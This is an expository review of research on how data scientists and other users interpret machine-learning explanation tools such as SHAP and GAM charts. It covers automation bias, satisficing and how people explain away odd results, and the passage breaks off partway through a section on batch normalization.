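Some respondents used the charts as the designers intended. One asked, "What the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Another questioned whether a bank should approve loans to married people and not single ones, since marital status was the model's most important input. A third refused to consider deploying the model without an overall test score. When the researchers asked how they would present the model to a customer, these sceptics tended to argue against using it.

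### Few people could say what the score meant

One axis of each type of chart shows a score, labelled "Score" for the GAM and "Shap value" for SHAP. The researchers asked respondents to describe what the score represented. For a SHAP chart of a single prediction, a good answer would be that the score is how much an input moves that prediction up or down from the average.

| Description of the score axis | Charts of single predictions | Charts of one input | Rankings of inputs |
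|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Correct but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

The top row probably understates what people knew, because someone who types "SHAP value" near the end of a 44-minute survey may be tired rather than ignorant. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to separate a rough grasp of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores. Fatigue is a less convincing explanation for the bottom row. People in that group often wrote that the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual income category, a belief that would lead them to misread every bar on the chart.

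Respondents also expected too much of the tools. Some said they would use the charts in their own work for jobs that no interpretability tool could do at the time, such as automatically checking a dataset for social bias. This can lead to omission errors, because a person who thinks the software checks for bias will assume there is none when it doesn't report any.

GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users, felt more confident that they understood them and found the task less demanding. This is consistent with the simpler arithmetic behind a GAM curve. Three of the researchers had helped write InterpretML, the GAM package, but they had committed to the comparison in advance.

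Some survey respondents may also have exaggerated their experience for a $20 gift card. Kaur and colleagues admitted anyone who rated their own machine-learning experience at 3 or more out of 7. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *From Curiosity to Caution*, when they first looked for data scientists on public forums. They received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge, but interviews revealed that most of these people knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The 2020 respondents had no such help, but if some of them did exaggerate their experience, the survey makes practitioners look worse than they are. This problem does not affect the 11 people whom Kaur and colleagues met in person.

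### Experience went with slightly more caution

Kaur and colleagues also compared experienced and inexperienced respondents. They had not preregistered these comparisons, so the results are better used to form hypotheses than to test them.

People who had used machine learning for longer, or for whom it was a bigger part of the job, answered more of the factual questions about the charts correctly. People with more years of experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, tended to rate the model as less ready for deployment. Those who found the explanations and the model reasonable tended to rate it as more ready.

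The paper describes experience as "strongly negatively correlated" with confidence in the explanations, and gives a correlation of −0.17. That is a weak correlation by any usual standard. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in confidence that goes along with experience:

$$(-0.17)^2 \approx 0.03$$

A straight-line relationship with experience does not explain the other 97 per cent. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model was −0.27, which still explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in confidence. Knowing how long someone had worked with machine learning would barely help predict how much they believed the charts.

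The link with experience is loose in individual cases. A respondent with two months' experience wrote that "the spike in age around 35–39 worries me", because the people in that group would grow older and the model did not account for it. A respondent with four years' experience looked at scrambled GAM charts and reported no red flags. Kaur and colleagues suggest that accurately understanding what the tool does matters more than years of practice, and that experience without this understanding can encourage people to rely on intuition. The two cases fit that suggestion, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

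### Did people trust what they admitted they did not understand?

MIT Technology Review reported that many of the study's participants happily used the charts to decide whether to deploy a model "despite admitting that they did not understand the math behind them". Kaur told the magazine that automation bias "was a very important factor that we had not considered".

Kaur and colleagues write of over-trust and misuse rather than automation bias. Automation bias is a later interpretation of their study, which, unlike Skitka's simulator, was not designed to measure it. The interpretation fits the notebook task fairly well, because participants had the data and the means to check it, and most did not find the faults. In the survey, however, people could not investigate for themselves, so only the charts and their own knowledge of the world could have warned them.

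The task also differs from a false fire warning, because the cockpit display was wrong while the genuine charts accurately showed what a bad model had learned. The spike was in effect a warning about the model, and the person who said it made sense took it as a sign that nothing was wrong.

The magazine's phrase about "admitting" is partly right. One participant said they had not understood SHAP values, and most of the 11 voiced some confusion about the numbers. But the 11 rated their understanding at 5.6 out of 7. They seem to have felt that they understood the general idea, even if the units puzzled them. The survey respondents who confused the score with the model's prediction presumably thought they were right, so they had no reason to admit anything.

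Much of the finding therefore reflects misunderstanding that people did not notice. Survey respondents who felt surer of their understanding tended to read the charts more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), but many could still have been confident and wrong. Telling practitioners not to rely on tools they do not understand would not help those who mistakenly believe they understand them.

Practitioners can use a tool correctly even with a shaky grasp of the theory. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), a paper on a different tool, includes interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners. Most of them successfully used the tool to answer questions about a model, although they struggled with background concepts such as prior class probabilities (how common each answer is before considering the evidence).

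MIT Technology Review also reported that false confidence made the 11 Microsoft employees keener to deploy the models, even when the explanations made no sense. But the deployment ratings and the scrambled charts came from the survey. More importantly, nobody in either part of the study worked without a tool, so there is no group to compare the participants with. Four of the 11 employees noticed the filled-in ages when they had a chart, but without one the number might have been eight or zero. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, later reused the age-38 fault in an experiment that included a group without a tool, and found that experience did not stop people from settling for a good-enough answer.

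In a later outline of a doctoral thesis, Kaur (2023) writes that practitioners end up "either over- or under-utilizing these tools", a more balanced summary than the popular version.

### A partial repeat at a Dutch bank

In a master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) repeated the notebook task with ten data scientists at the bank ING. The census data is a standard teaching example that participants might recognize, so Baghele used credit records instead. The model predicted whether a borrower would repay a loan secured on their home. Baghele replaced the average age of credit accounts with the mean, 78 months, for a tenth of the good borrowers, which produced a spike like the one at age 38.

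| Problem | Kaur and colleagues | Baghele |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps filled with the average | 4 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| Duplicate categories | 1 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Redundant inputs | 3 of 11 | 2 of 10 |
| Arbitrary categories | 3 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Too few examples | 8 of 11 | 4 of 10 |

The bank's data scientists were much better at noticing the spike, but no better at anything else. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, a gap as large as the one in the top row would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time, but it is the most striking of five comparisons, which weakens the evidence. One possible reason for the gap is that the bank's participants answered aloud while they looked at the charts, which gave them more opportunity to remark on something odd. Another is that almost anyone can invent a reason why people do well at 38, but an average account age of 78 months has no obvious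 explanation. Baghele also suspected that more familiar inputs would have led to more mistakes of this kind.

Baghele found little misuse, and nobody at the bank justified an answer by the tool's popularity. These results differ from the earlier study's partly because the two studies use their terms differently. One bank employee said the curve made sense, wondered aloud why it jumped, and then gave the top rating for both understanding and reasonableness. Baghele counts noticing something odd and not pursuing it as disuse, because the person failed to use the tool to its full potential. Kaur and colleagues counted a very similar reaction to the age-38 spike as misuse. Baghele found disuse in five of the ten participants, so the behaviour was common at the bank too. Baghele coded all the interviews alone because the data were confidential, so nobody else could check these judgements.

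The readiness ratings differ more clearly. On average, the bank's data scientists rated their likelihood of deploying the model at 2.85 out of 7, whereas most of the 2020 survey respondents had leaned towards deployment. The models were not equally good, and some of the bank's participants objected that theirs was not accurate enough. Others wanted to ask colleagues on the business side whether the patterns made sense. Some admitted that they did not clearly understand the explanatory charts and were reluctant to deploy the model because of it.

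## Do explanation tools make practitioners more careful?

The 2020 study of data scientists and its partial repeat at ING had no comparison group without an interpretability tool. *Interpretability Gone Bad*, the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, included such a group. People in it spent about five times as long on questions about a model as people with a tool did, and got more answers right.

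That is good evidence against the idea that practitioners will examine a model closely once they can see how it works. It is weaker evidence that the charts themselves caused the low scores, because the group without a tool had to write code, and the people with tools scored so low that some may hardly have tried.

### Five groups, one set of questions

Kaur and colleagues recruited 119 practitioners through social media, messaging platforms and mailing lists. They averaged a little over three years of machine learning work, and the most common job was data scientist. Each person got a notebook for running code and answered questions about it in a separate survey. The notebook contained the census data from the 2020 study with two of its faults: missing ages were filled in as 38, and education was included twice.

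The researchers split the participants into five groups:

- 25 people had a trained model and no interpretability tool;
- 24 saw the charts of a GAM;
- 25 saw SHAP charts of a more complex model;
- 22 used Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard, an interactive tool, with the GAM;
- 23 used Google's What-If Tool, also interactive, with the more complex model and its SHAP credits.

The interactive tools let people filter the data, compare records, or edit one record and watch the prediction change.

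People without a tool could still explain the model, but it took more work. Their notebook included code that ranked the inputs by importance. It also included code that calculated how predictions varied with a single input, but they would have had to plot the numbers themselves. To explain single predictions, they had only a link to a software package.

Kaur and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses. They expected static charts to make people faster and less accurate, and interactive tools to make them slower and more accurate.

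### Wrong answers designed to look right

The main test had five multiple-choice questions, such as which age range was most likely to have a high income, or which change to a person's record would flip the model's prediction. Each question had five options, two of them correct. One correct option also agreed with common beliefs about income, so a person could reach it without much analysis. Of the three wrong options, one looked right at a glance at the charts, one matched a common belief about income, and one did neither.

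For one question, participants saw the chart for a single person, with the model's prediction cropped out, and had to choose what the model had predicted and why. The correct answer was a high income, because the positive contributions added up to more than the negative ones. The visual trap was a low income, "because the intercept has a significant negative influence". The intercept is the starting value to which a GAM adds each input's contribution. The third option was also a low income, but because the person had never married.

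With invented numbers, suppose that the starting value is −1.5 and that four inputs contribute 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4:

$$-1.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.3$$

The longest bar on this chart is negative, but the bars add up to a positive total, which means a 57 per cent chance of a high income. Someone who looks only at the longest bar, and skips the one line of addition, will choose the wrong answer.

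### Faster and less accurate

People without a tool answered 59.2 per cent of the questions correctly and took 19.7 minutes on average. The groups with a tool averaged 41 to 44 per cent correct and took 3 to 5 minutes. Which tool people had made no detectable difference to their speed or accuracy.

Kaur and colleagues summarize the gap as "17% less accurate", but it is about 17 percentage points. As a proportion of what people achieved without a tool, the loss is larger:

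$$\frac{59.2 - 42.3}{59.2} \approx 29\%$$

Either way, it amounts to a little less than one question per person.

The difference in time is less precise than it looks. In the group without a tool, the standard deviation was 17.3 minutes, almost as large as the average of 19.7. Since nobody can take less than zero minutes, a spread that wide means that a few people took very long, and the typical person probably took less than the average. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that it was hard to measure how long people spent exploring the data. Charts are also meant partly to save time, so speed alone is not a sign of carelessness.

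Other behaviour suggests that people without a tool were more careful. They read documentation and wrote their own code far more often. They were also less confident in their answers and more cautious about using the data and the model in the real world.

### Scores close to chance

Two of the five options were correct, so random guessing would score 40 per cent on average, and the groups with tools did barely better. Combining the accuracy scores with the paper's counts of how many answers of each type people chose gives the full breakdown.

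| Type of answer | Random choice | No tool | Any of the four tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Correct and plausible | 20% | 4% | 17% |
| Plausible but wrong | 40% | 35% | 43% |
| Wrong, with nothing to recommend it | 20% | 6% | 15% |

People with tools chose plausible answers 60 per cent of the time, which Kaur and colleagues treat as a sign that they settled for whatever seemed good enough. But three of the five options were plausible, so random choice would produce the same figure. People with tools also did not fall for the traps much more often than people without one (43 against 35 per cent). The groups differed most in how often they chose the answer that was correct but not obvious.

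Perhaps the charts misled people on some questions and helped on others, and the average happened to be near 40 per cent. Some people with tools may also have clicked through the survey without much thought. They spent about 50 seconds on each question, and the $25 gift card did not depend on their score. The researchers removed seven responses with spam-like text, but someone could have passed this check by typing one sensible sentence and guessing the rest.

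Guessers would also have lowered the score of the group without a tool, unless the harder task made them quit. Kaur and colleagues added hints because they feared that people in this group would give up, but they do not report how many people in each group gave up.

### Bounded rationality and "good enough" answers

Kaur and colleagues explain their results by bounded rationality, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon. It holds that people decide as sensibly as they can with limited time, information and mental capacity. They usually satisfice, accepting an option once it meets their own standard of "good enough" rather than comparing every option as an ideal decision-maker would. The researchers give the example of a diner who orders a highly rated dish from a delivery app without reading the whole menu.

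The diner will probably eat well. Satisficing relies on shortcuts rather than chance, and whether it works depends on the shortcut. The traps exploited two common ones: anchoring on whatever a person notices first, and relying on whatever comes to mind most easily.

On this account, a chart shows practitioners what looks like an answer before they have worked out what the question requires. Someone without a chart must first decide what to calculate, which is hard to do without thinking about the model. Participants' comments support this account. Those with static charts felt they understood everything very quickly and said the charts agreed with what "common sense would suggest".

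This resembles automation bias, but the charts were accurate, as in the 2020 study, and a person who chose the intercept answer had misread a correct chart. The test measured how well people understood a model, which is not quite the same as whether they would notice that it was faulty.

Kaur and colleagues did find that people with more correct answers tended to be less confident in them (a correlation of −0.25), to suspect more errors in the data (0.30) and to be less willing to use the data and model in practice (−0.28). Each correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. They were also calculated across all five groups, and the people without a tool were both more accurate and less confident, so the correlations may partly reflect that difference between groups. The researchers offer these results only as hypotheses for later work.

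### Why interactive tools did not help

People who used interactive tools spent no more time and answered no more accurately than people with static charts. The researchers had expected interactive tools to encourage more thought because, unlike static charts, they let users test an idea, for example by changing someone's age and watching the prediction change.

The two groups with interactive tools found the task harder, averaging 4.5 and 4.7 on a seven-point scale of mental effort, compared with 3.3 and 3.5 for the groups with static charts. They also opened more than twice as many hints and had a less accurate idea of what their tools could do. One user of the What-If Tool complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". A user of the Explanation Dashboard said that one small change took too many clicks. Some people gave up on most of the features and used the tool only to confirm what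 they already believed.

Kaur and colleagues call this "surviving". In their view, people with static charts stopped early because the charts seemed easy, while people with interactive tools resorted to guessing because the screens were exhausting. The group without a tool supposedly had to work hard enough to stay engaged, but not so hard that the task overwhelmed them.

This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after the interactive tools had failed to do what they predicted. The evidence for a midpoint is also thin. The group without a tool rated its effort at 4.2, which was not a statistically significant difference from the interactive groups' ratings. In a better test, researchers would first predict where accuracy would peak and then vary the amount of effort.

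### Did the charts do harm, or did the coding help?

The people without a tool had no ready-made charts and had to write code to see much of the model's behaviour. Their higher scores could mean either that charts discourage thought or that writing code encourages it. People in the other groups could also have written code in their notebooks but mostly did not, which fits both explanations. A sixth group that had charts but had to write some code first would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

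Taking the charts away might not make data scientists more careful at work. In the experiment, people without charts had little else to do but investigate the model, whereas a data scientist at work might check only the overall accuracy score.

Hints may also have contributed to the difference in scores, but they can't explain it alone. People without a tool opened 3.1 of the five hints on average, about twice as many as people with static charts, and the hint for the question about the cropped prediction contained the chart that the other groups could see from the start. But the interactive groups opened even more hints and still scored 41 and 42 per cent.

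The questions may also have favoured the people without a tool. The researchers wrote one wrong option per question to look right to someone who glanced at the charts, and such an option is unlikely to tempt a person who has not seen them. These options were not unfair, since real charts do contain misleading features, such as a long intercept bar, but the size of the gap depends on how many of them the researchers wrote and how convincing they were. With only five questions, changing even one could have moved the result noticeably, and Kaur and colleagues accept that another task or set of questions might change it.

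### Explanations attached to wrong advice

Studies of other users test more directly whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Participants make decisions with an AI that is sometimes wrong, and the researchers vary whether it gives reasons.

*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation, designed from principles of cognitive psychology, in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce errors from relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them. Yet people finished faster and were often more accurate overall. These results are compatible, since the monitoring aid in Skitka's simulator also raised the average score while causing some errors.

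#### 228 people judging competition entries

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested how written rationales affected people screening entries to a real competition. MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, had asked for ideas to make health care fairer. The researchers asked 72 experts and 156 community volunteers to decide which of 48 entries met the minimum standard for the next round. GPT-4 recommended whether to pass or reject each entry. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to two of three conditions: no AI, recommendations alone, or recommendations with a written rationale.

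A SHAP chart is calculated from the model, whereas GPT-4 produced these rationales the same way it produced its recommendations, by generating likely text. A rationale therefore might not describe what led to the recommendation. Lane and colleagues regard such text as a plausible story that fits the output.

People with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than people without it. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds, adding a rationale made no significant difference. When the grounds were a matter of judgement, people followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with a rationale. This held for both experts and volunteers, probably because readers can check a factual claim against the entry but have no comparable way to check a judgement, so a fluent argument persuades them more.

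The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. People who clicked more on a recommendation to reject on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly when it came with a rationale. Close reading may lead to doubt, or people who already disagreed may have gone looking for support.

The extra agreement did not lead to better decisions in either version of the paper. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI did better than people working alone, and that rationales brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version in which only the recommendations without rationales improved decisions. In that version, people with rationales wrongly rejected more entries because they overruled bad advice less often.

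The two accounts differ on whether people with rationales did better than people with no AI. They agree that rationales made people follow the AI more often but didn't help them do better than people given recommendations alone. "Wrongly" here means that an independent panel of experts would have let the entry through. The panel's view is a reasonable standard, but nobody yet knows which of the rejected ideas would have worked.

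#### Better explanations for wrong answers

An explanation can be convincing whether or not the answer is right. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people an AI that answered questions about short texts and was wrong half the time. Some saw the words that software or other people had picked out as supposedly mattering most to the AI. Others read a written explanation, and two comparison groups got no explanation.

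The groups' scores did not differ significantly, but people who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations scored higher. The group that saw the explanations people rated least helpful had the highest average score. Pafla and colleagues point out that distrust helps when an AI is wrong half the time, so it might lower scores with a more reliable system. They worry more generally that explanations that make correct answers easier to accept will do the same for wrong ones.

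*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes explanations written by language models as shortcuts to trust rather than decision aids. If that is right, asking practitioners whether they like a tool is a poor way to evaluate it.

Doctors may face a similar problem. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images with AI advice. In some situations, the explanations may have done more harm than good.

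These experiments are a small sample of explainable AI research, which seldom tests its products on people. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7 per cent, backed up their claims about human understanding with tests on people, according to Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, a Croatian news report. Pafla and colleagues cite a review that found nine suitable studies among hundreds. Across those nine, adding explanations to an AI's advice had no significant effect on how well people classified things.

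### When explanations helped

An average effect near zero can hide explanations that help and others that hurt. The researcher Helena Vasconcelos argues that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, she discusses an earlier experiment in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as reading the passage and answering the question unaided. She was not surprised that people simply accepted the AI's answer.

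Vasconcelos and her colleagues varied how hard the explanations were to use in a maze-solving task and whether pay depended on performance. According to Kaur and colleagues' summary, people relied less on wrong output under some of these conditions. Mazes are unusually well suited to explanations, because a person can trace a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. The charts in the census notebook offered no such quick way to check whether the model was sound.

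Pay can also discourage people from looking at an AI's reasons. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), a Spanish version of a Harvard Business Review article, describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School. Participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans, with an AI that flagged some applicants as riskier. They often chose not to see the AI's reasons, even though these might have revealed that race or gender had influenced its assessment. They skipped the reasons more often when their bonus depended on whether the loan was repaid.

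Chan's participants had explanations available and could read them, but they had a motive not to look because knowing more could have made a profitable decision uncomfortable. Bounded rationality does not explain this well, because it describes people who want a good answer and stop searching too soon. A practitioner whose bonus depends on launching a model might have a similar motive, though the experiment did not test practitioners.

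Researchers have also had some success by choosing which explanations people see. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), a language model analysed how each fact about a person affected a prediction of their income or of whether they would reoffend. An algorithm then selected which analyses to show. It was designed to nudge people towards the AI's recommendation in some cases and away from it in others. The selected analyses agreed with the recommendation more often when the goal was to nudge people towards it. People made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately.

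Those explanations helped because the way they were selected carried information about whether the AI was likely to be right. SHAP charts don't carry this information, because the credits add up whether the prediction is right or wrong. However, selecting explanations this way requires an estimate of the right decision, and a system with a good enough estimate could give better advice instead.

Seeing how a model works can even make people reject good advice. Sara Brown, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes research by Tim DeStefano, Katherine Kellogg and others in which people were more inclined to second-guess an algorithm when they could see how it reached its recommendations. The extra scrutiny helps only if people can tell which recommendations to question. Overruling a sound model because its workings look odd is algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake to automation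 bias.

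## How do people explain away results that look wrong?

People tend to explain away an odd result in four steps. They notice it, look for anything that could have caused it, stop at the first plausible cause, and become more confident in the result than before without testing it. The survey respondent who thought that widowed people had higher incomes because they inherit assets may have taken all four steps in a few seconds.

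Suppose a model predicts which customers will cancel a subscription, and it gives a high risk to people born on 1 January. This happens because the sign-up form records 1 January for anyone who skips the question about date of birth, and people who skip questions tend to be less committed customers. An analyst who doesn't know this finds the result odd. She then decides that these people cancel because their birthday falls just after the holidays, when many households review their spending, and she moves on. She could have found the fault in a minute by counting the customers by birthday. But her explanation isn't absurd, and she would probably defend it sincerely.

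### Where the reasons come from

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often explain their own judgements without knowing what caused them. In one of their studies, 52 people compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

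Nisbett and Wilson propose that people in this situation explain a judgement by asking what would normally lead to it and giving whatever fits, rather than by looking back at how they reached it. Knit and weave, unlike position on a table, seem like good reasons to prefer a pair of stockings.

To test this idea, Nisbett and a colleague asked women to read a long job application. They varied whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of these five facts had influenced each rating. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgments.

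| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' accounts with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of readers' accounts with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers' accounts closely matched the outsiders' guesses, whether or not the accounts were right. Both groups knew what is thought to be a sign of intelligence, and that rule happened to match how the readers had judged it, but the rules both groups used for the other three qualities did not match the readers' judgments. Each correlation rests on only five facts, so the difference between −0.31 and 0.14 means little, but readers and outsiders agreed on all four qualities. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a person's account shows insight only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

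Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. They concede that, to avoid looking silly, shoppers in one study may have denied that an item's position affected their choice. They expect people to be right when the real cause is both prominent and plausible. A car mechanic can say fairly accurately why he suspects the carburettor, because mechanics learn explicit rules for diagnosing faults.

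They also suggest that people look for causes about as large as the effect and overlook things that failed to happen. Insomniacs in one study blamed stress or chronic anxiety and ignored smaller causes such as an overheated bedroom. Both habits would mislead the analyst in the 1 January example, because the cause was a minor setting in a form and a question that customers had not answered.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

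The stocking study shows that the group gave wrong reasons, but not which individuals did. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify them. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

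People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 swapped trials (13 per cent). Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26 per cent. Independent raters found the reasons people gave for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons they gave for real choices. Some reasons for swapped faces could apply only to the face in the person's hand, such as dark hair when the person had picked a blonde. Others fitted only the original choice, such as a smile when the face in hand was solemn. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

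Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice when their choice is swapped but keep quiet. In their computer version of the experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the software swapped eight of their choices. People mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time, and correctly identified 84 per cent after the researchers told them about the trick. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures, even when they said nothing.

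Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Eight of these ten said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen, and nine had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

This does not show that people in the 2005 study noticed the swaps, because Grassi and colleagues used more of them, did not use a card trick, and showed each picture for five seconds before asking for a reason. When they repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned, so some probably did miss the change.

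A data scientist who fluently explains a strange chart may likewise have noticed that it was strange. The participant who said "not sure why" before accepting the spike at age 38 apparently had noticed.

### Why a story raises confidence

People usually feel surer once they have thought of a cause, even though they have no new evidence. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of experiments on this effect, found that people become more confident that a possibility is true after explaining or imagining it. According to the review, this happens because people explain something by temporarily assuming that it is true and asking how well it accounts for the evidence. Tešić and Hahn add that some features of an explanation, such as simplicity, make people more likely to believe it.

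The trouble with this procedure is that it considers only one cause. For the 1 January customers, let $B$ be a real birthday effect, $D$ the default date in the form, and $E$ the pattern in the chart. The relative odds of the two causes after seeing the chart are

$$\frac{P(B \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid B)}{P(E \mid D)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(D)}$$

The analyst noticed that a birthday effect would produce the pattern, so $P(E \mid B)$ is high, say 0.9. But the default date would produce it just as reliably, so the first fraction on the right is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the chart is no evidence for her explanation over the default date. If the default date was five times as likely before she saw the chart, it is still five times as likely afterwards.

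Counting birthdays is different because the two causes would produce different counts. An unusually large number of customers born on 1 January is nearly certain if the form fills in that date by default, and very unlikely otherwise. If those probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, finding such a large number multiplies the odds that the form has this default by 99.

People can also keep believing an explanation after learning that the evidence for it was false. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave people two case studies which suggested that taking risks makes someone either a better or a worse firefighter. Some participants wrote an explanation of the link. The researchers then revealed that they had made up the cases. Many participants still believed in the link, especially those who had written an explanation. An analyst who learns that a chart came from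 faulty data may likewise keep believing her explanation of it.

### Sensemaking and plausibility

The organizational theorist Karl Weick studied how people at work interpret surprising events, a process he called sensemaking. He argued that they need to understand events just well enough to get on with what they are doing. They want a story that is coherent, memorable and acceptable to colleagues. Accuracy comes second, in his view, partly because people often cannot tell whether an interpretation is accurate until they have acted on it.

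*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) applies Weick's theory of sensemaking to the explanations that accompany machine-learning models. It derives a claim about interpretability tools from each of Weick's seven properties of sensemaking. The claim about plausibility is that people who have a plausible explanation will not look for the accurate one. The claim about identity is that people prefer explanations that flatter their view of themselves. Other claims concern the cues that happen to catch people's eye and the timing of explanations. If a tool gives its explanation first, people are less likely to think about what the explanation might be.

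One example of the theory is a radiologist who uses a model to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The tool highlights the parts of each image that mattered most to the prediction. Some are inside the lungs, as expected, but others are at the edge of the image. The radiologist might explain those by supposing that the patient coughed and moved. In research that the example draws on, the models relied partly on markers that varied with how the X-ray was taken and happened to correlate with the diagnosis.

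The radiologist is fictional, and *Sensible AI* reports no new experiment. Plausibility overlaps with satisficing, the habit of stopping at a good-enough answer, but sensemaking also involves other people. A data scientist's explanation has to satisfy a manager or a client as well as the data scientist.

### Counterintuitive results in a company

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes how people at a large American e-commerce company explain away results that look wrong. Passi worked there as a data scientist for six months, with the company's agreement to be studied, and the two researchers conducted more than 50 interviews with its staff.

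One team tried to predict which customers of a subsidiary would cancel. Only about 30 per cent of the customers flagged by the better of two models did cancel. The team was disappointed at first but became less so, although the scores did not improve. Its members reasoned that human behaviour is partly random and that 30 per cent was better than nothing. They should have compared it with the share of all customers who cancel. If that share is 5 per cent, the model's list is six times as good as a random one, but if it is 30 per cent, the list is no better than random.

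The team then showed the subsidiary's business analysts which inputs the models relied on most. Within minutes the analysts called the results useful. They had not inspected any customer accounts, and performance figures came up only once in the hour. The top inputs persuaded them because these were things they already focused on.

One analyst did ask why an input that the business considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager suggested that the business might already be acting on it, so that it no longer separated customers who left from those who stayed. This can happen. If staff phone every customer who complains, and the calls work, complaints will stop predicting cancellations. But the reply also made the model very hard to fault. An expected input at the top of the list showed that the model had understood the business, and an expected input further down showed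 that the business had changed. (Full agreement could count against a model too. On another project, business staff rejected a model that only confirmed what they knew.)

Data scientists, too, sometimes settled on an explanation too quickly. On a project about car loans for people with poor credit, a data scientist noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month. He suspected errors in the data and wanted to fix them. His superiors told him to leave the records alone, because someone with a good salary may still have debts or a past bankruptcy. Their explanation was probably better than his, since they knew more about borrowers, but nobody at the meeting checked it either.

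The same data scientist later built a neural network to predict which applicants had credit scores above 500. The business team disliked the results and could not follow his explanation of the method. He did not think it mattered how the model reached its decisions, and compared it to a child who learns to say "hi" without anyone asking why. His director was more careful. The director could describe the type of model and how the team had tested it, but could not explain why one customer scored 0.90 and another 0.84. Without that explanation, he hoped the business would give the model "implicit trust with explicit verification", accepting it provisionally and then running a pilot. If the pilot failed, he would call the project a failure.

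The director was not asking anyone to trust the model blindly. A pilot would have tested the model better than any explanation could, particularly because its headline figure overstated its accuracy. Of the applicants it placed above 500, 76 per cent belonged there, but only after the data scientist had deleted everyone whose score fell between 476 and 525, the hardest cases. The business team refused even a pilot because it had no explanation it could believe. Such a team might agree to pilot a worse model if the explanation were more convincing.

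### A published guess: batch normalization

Researchers also publish untested explanations. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that machine learning papers often present speculation as explanation. One of their examples concerns batch normalization, a widely used technique for training neural networks.

A neural network processes data in layers, each of which passes numbers to the next. During training, the network sees examples in small batches. Batch normalization takes the values $x$ that one unit produces across a batch, subtracts their mean $\mu$, and divides by their standard deviation:

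$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

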